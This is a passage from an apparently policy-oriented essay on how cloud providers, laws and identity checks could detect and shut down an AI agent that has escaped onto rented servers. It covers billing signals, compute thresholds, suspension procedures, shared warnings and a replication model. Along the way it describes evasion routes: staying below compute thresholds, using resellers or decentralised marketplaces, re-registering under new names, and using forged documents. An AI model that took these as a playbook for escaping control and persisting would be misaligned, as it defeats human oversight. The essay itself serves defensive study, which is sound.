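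The firewall detected the behaviour but did not identify its cause. The team needed training records to trace it to the agent. An outside host would not have had those records but could still have stopped the machine.

The case also makes detection look easier than it would be after an escape. Mining and probing are among the activities hosts most want to detect. TechRadar's *This top cloud hosting provider has banned cryptomining* reports that Hetzner banned mining after some customers had used its storage for it. An agent that only runs a model and logs in to mail accounts does neither. Customers typically turn on a managed firewall to protect themselves, and an escaped agent would be very unlikely to choose one that reported its behaviour. Even in Alibaba's case, the violations continued after the first alarm.

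A host that doesn't look inside its customers' machines can still see their traffic, processor use and bills. Sudden changes in these are easy to spot. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made over 15,000 calls in less than an hour. Steady use, however, attracts little attention. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) similarly questions whether hosts that watch for unusual amounts of computing will notice harmful work, since it may not need enough computing to stand out.

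A rough calculation supports this doubt. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking how much computing each customer has used, with the formula

computing = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of processors

An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it would do about 10^21 operations in a month (2.6 million seconds). In 2023 the US government required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is 100,000 times as many. A check designed to find the training of large models would therefore not detect a single agent running on one processor.

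### Why a provider would act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives providers a legal reason to respond to complaints. Under Article 6(1), a host is not liable for illegal material it stores for a customer as long as it doesn't know about the material. Once it knows, it has to act quickly to keep this protection. A precise report from the mail company can therefore create a legal risk for the provider.

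This incentive has three weaknesses. The law sets no deadline in hours. Losing the protection does not by itself make the provider liable, because the victim still needs a claim under national law. And since the Act imposes no general duty on hosts to monitor their customers, a provider that never looks for abuse is in a safer position than one that looks and then delays acting. Article 6 also deals mainly with stored content, so it is less clear how far it applies to break-ins launched from a rented machine.

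How a provider handles a complaint depends partly on how much the customer pays. If a server brings in $5 a month and an employee costs $30 an hour, spending 20 minutes on a complaint uses up two months' revenue. The provider will be tempted to suspend the customer without looking closely, or to ignore the complaint. An agent that needs 13 processors pays about $28,000 a month at the price assumed earlier. That easily covers an investigation, but it also gives the provider a reason to believe the customer's explanation.

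A wrongly suspended customer has little chance of compensation. AWS excludes lost profits and limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, which is $60 for a customer who pays $5 a month and $336,000 for one who pays $28,000. These limits don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct if the customer is in the EU and contracts with AWS's European company. Hetzner's *Cloud and vServer Service Agreement* limits compensation for an outage to a credit of one month's fee, and a customer who wants more has to rely on the general terms. Fear of a lawsuit is therefore unlikely to stop a provider from acting on a reasonable complaint.

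Other companies can also put pressure on a provider. If a provider has a reputation for hosting attacks, its addresses may end up on blacklists that stop its honest customers' e-mail from arriving. The provider also depends on the companies that process its card payments and carry its traffic, and they have their own terms of service.

### Resellers, marketplaces and new names

Many companies rent out servers that another company owns. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) reports the US government's concern that foreign resellers of American cloud services generally do not track who their customers are. If an agent rents from such a reseller, the server's owner knows only the reseller's identity. The owner can switch that server off, but it cannot tell which of the reseller's other servers the same customer is using. Suspending the reseller's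 whole account would stop them all, but it would also stop the servers of every honest customer.

Contracts can extend the duty to a provider's customers. The American network company Hurricane Electric requires customers to enforce rules like its own on their clients and to answer complaints promptly. It can cut off, without a refund, a customer that breaks its policy. People can also complain to the network company when a provider ignores them, because the provider needs a network to reach the internet. But a provider with several network suppliers can stay online after losing one, and a network company may hesitate to disconnect thousands of people because of a single server. As in the model of unresponsive providers, the agent may need only a few that never react.

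Some computing marketplaces have no single operator. Owners offer their machines, and a program on a public ledger matches them with customers and passes on the payments. There may be no company that can close a customer's account. The owner of the machine can still end the rental, but may not know what is running on it, and a complainant may be unable to identify the owner. If the owner ends the rental, the agent can rent another machine through the same marketplace.

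Using such a marketplace is still risky for an agent. A machine's owner has physical control of it and may be able to copy the agent's login keys or empty its wallet. Many of the machines are also likely to be too small for a large model or to go offline without warning, so a marketplace would best suit light agents and small models. Whoever runs the marketplace's website or maintains its program may be able to refuse certain wallets, although some customers could use the program directly.

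A suspended customer can also return under a new name. Opening an AWS account requires a working e-mail address and payment method. Informaten may suspend a customer for giving a false identity, but it must first discover that the identity is false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer turned away by one provider can also spread its computing across several other providers or several countries.

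A customer who has been removed would find it harder to return to a host that knows its customers personally. The University of Hamburg's *Terms of Use* require every project with a virtual server to name a technical contact, who also appears in the university's address records as the person responsible. A university can do this because its customers are its own staff and departments, whereas a company that signs up strangers around the world has to check documents.

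### Identity checks for cloud customers

The United States has come close to requiring such checks. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draw up rules because foreign hackers were using American servers and switching between them faster than investigators could follow. On 29 January 2024, after President Biden issued a further order, the department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. According to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), the companies would have been responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance too.

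AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats that order as having imposed identity checks, but the order only led to the proposal.

If the rule had come into force, it would have made it harder for an agent to open a first account with an American company, but it would not have applied to a provider in B with no connection to the United States. Because the rule concerned foreign customers, an agent would also have had a reason to pose as an American.

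A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but it is meant to keep China and certain other countries from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), companies from those countries need a licence to get more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", an official measure of processing power, from one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. An agent that needs one processor, or even 13, is far below it.

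The rule may still help data centres learn more about their customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include companies from the restricted countries, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that suppliers and operators may need to know more about their customers' customers. That could reveal who some resellers' clients are. But suppliers are asking where a company has its headquarters, and they can learn that without learning whether anybody is in charge of the software. WilmerHale also doubts whether the department has the legal authority for every part of the rule.

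*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites an objection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that identity checks conflict with other rules, including those on privacy. Every provider would also hold copies of its customers' documents, which criminals could steal and use to open accounts under other people's names. Limiting the checks to customers who rent powerful processors would reduce this risk but would not cover light agents.

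Existing rules also assume that the applicant is human. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security when agents buy and sell, raises the question of who the customer is when an agent controls the wallet. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers with a proposal that any agent taking economically significant actions be registered under a special legal form and show its credentials. Businesses would have to check those credentials, and a business that failed to do so could share liability for any harm the agent caused.

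Server rental providers are well placed to check customers' identities because they already ask for a name and a payment method. The drawback is that an escaped agent would claim to be a person, so human customers would also have to prove that they are human. Even if an agent passed the check with help from an accomplice or with forged documents, which models can probably now produce, the provider's records would give investigators a name, a photograph or a payment to follow up.

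### Suspension without a judge

The main objection to private suspension is that the provider investigates the customer and decides the case while having its own interest in the outcome. AWS needs only to determine reasonably that a customer's activity "could" cause liability or be fraudulent, a much lower standard than a court would normally apply before stopping a business. Nobody outside the company reviews the decision before it takes effect. A government that cannot meet the legal test for an order may also be tempted to send AWS a request instead, since the contract allows AWS to comply.

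Customers have few ways to appeal a suspension. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons when they suspend someone over illegal content or a breach of their terms, but its rules on internal complaints and out-of-court settlement cover only platforms that show users' material to the public. Someone who rents a server can't use them. A customer whose contract is with AWS's American company has to go to arbitration unless the claim is small enough for small claims court. A small business may lose its customers long before an arbitrator reaches a decision.

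Defenders reply that a suspension is quick and reversible. Locking the wrong machine for three hours is a nuisance, while waiting ten months for a formal request could expose hundreds more people to the agent. This is a poor argument for deletion, though, because deleted data may not be recoverable. AWS promises not to remove a customer's data for 30 days after an ordinary termination, but makes no such promise when it terminates for cause.

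Providers could answer much of the objection by separating suspension from permanent closure. They could suspend a machine based on logs that a second person can check, preserve its contents, and have an employee who was not involved review the case within a day. Permanent closure would have to wait until the customer had a chance to respond, as Informaten's terms already provide in most cases.

A provider reviewing a suspension has to allow for the possibility that the customer writing in is the agent. Because a well-written explanation proves very little, the provider could require an identity check before lifting the suspension. The check would take an honest customer a few minutes and would be needed only in disputed cases, which also partly answers the privacy concern. An agent would have to either give up the server or produce a person whom investigators can question.

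### Warnings shared between providers

A suspension protects other providers only if they hear about it. A provider that suspends the agent has little commercial reason to warn its competitors, and the firms that removed phishing sites refused to share their lists. Some information is shared through blacklists. Hetzner works with organisations that maintain them and contacts customers whose IP addresses are listed. But these lists are of little use against an agent that gets a new address with every server.

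A better warning would contain the features that could link an agent's servers under a standing order, such as a shared login key or wallet. A provider could automatically check new accounts for these features without learning the suspended customer's name. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly concludes that the audits it describes would probably need a platform for cloud companies to share information, because a customer could otherwise split its work among several of them.

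The model of many copies gives an idea of the benefit. If warnings lead providers to refuse a share f of the new accounts, the rate of new copies falls from b to b(1 − f). Extinction is certain once this is no greater than the removal rate d, or in other words once

f ≥ 1 − d/b

If an agent copies itself every ten days and providers remove each copy after 12 days on average, they would have to refuse one in six new accounts to keep the number of copies from growing. If removal takes 30 days, they would have to refuse two in three. The true shares would be higher, because an agent that one provider refuses can try another.

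Sharing warnings also makes mistakes worse. A customer whom one provider suspends in error can normally go to another, but a shared warning could shut that customer out of every large provider at once. Competition authorities may also object if rival companies agree on whom to refuse. Each warning should therefore include the evidence and expire after a few weeks, and each provider that receives it should decide for itself whether to act. A wrongly listed customer also needs one place to complain, because correcting the same mistake at 20 companies could take longer than the original suspension.
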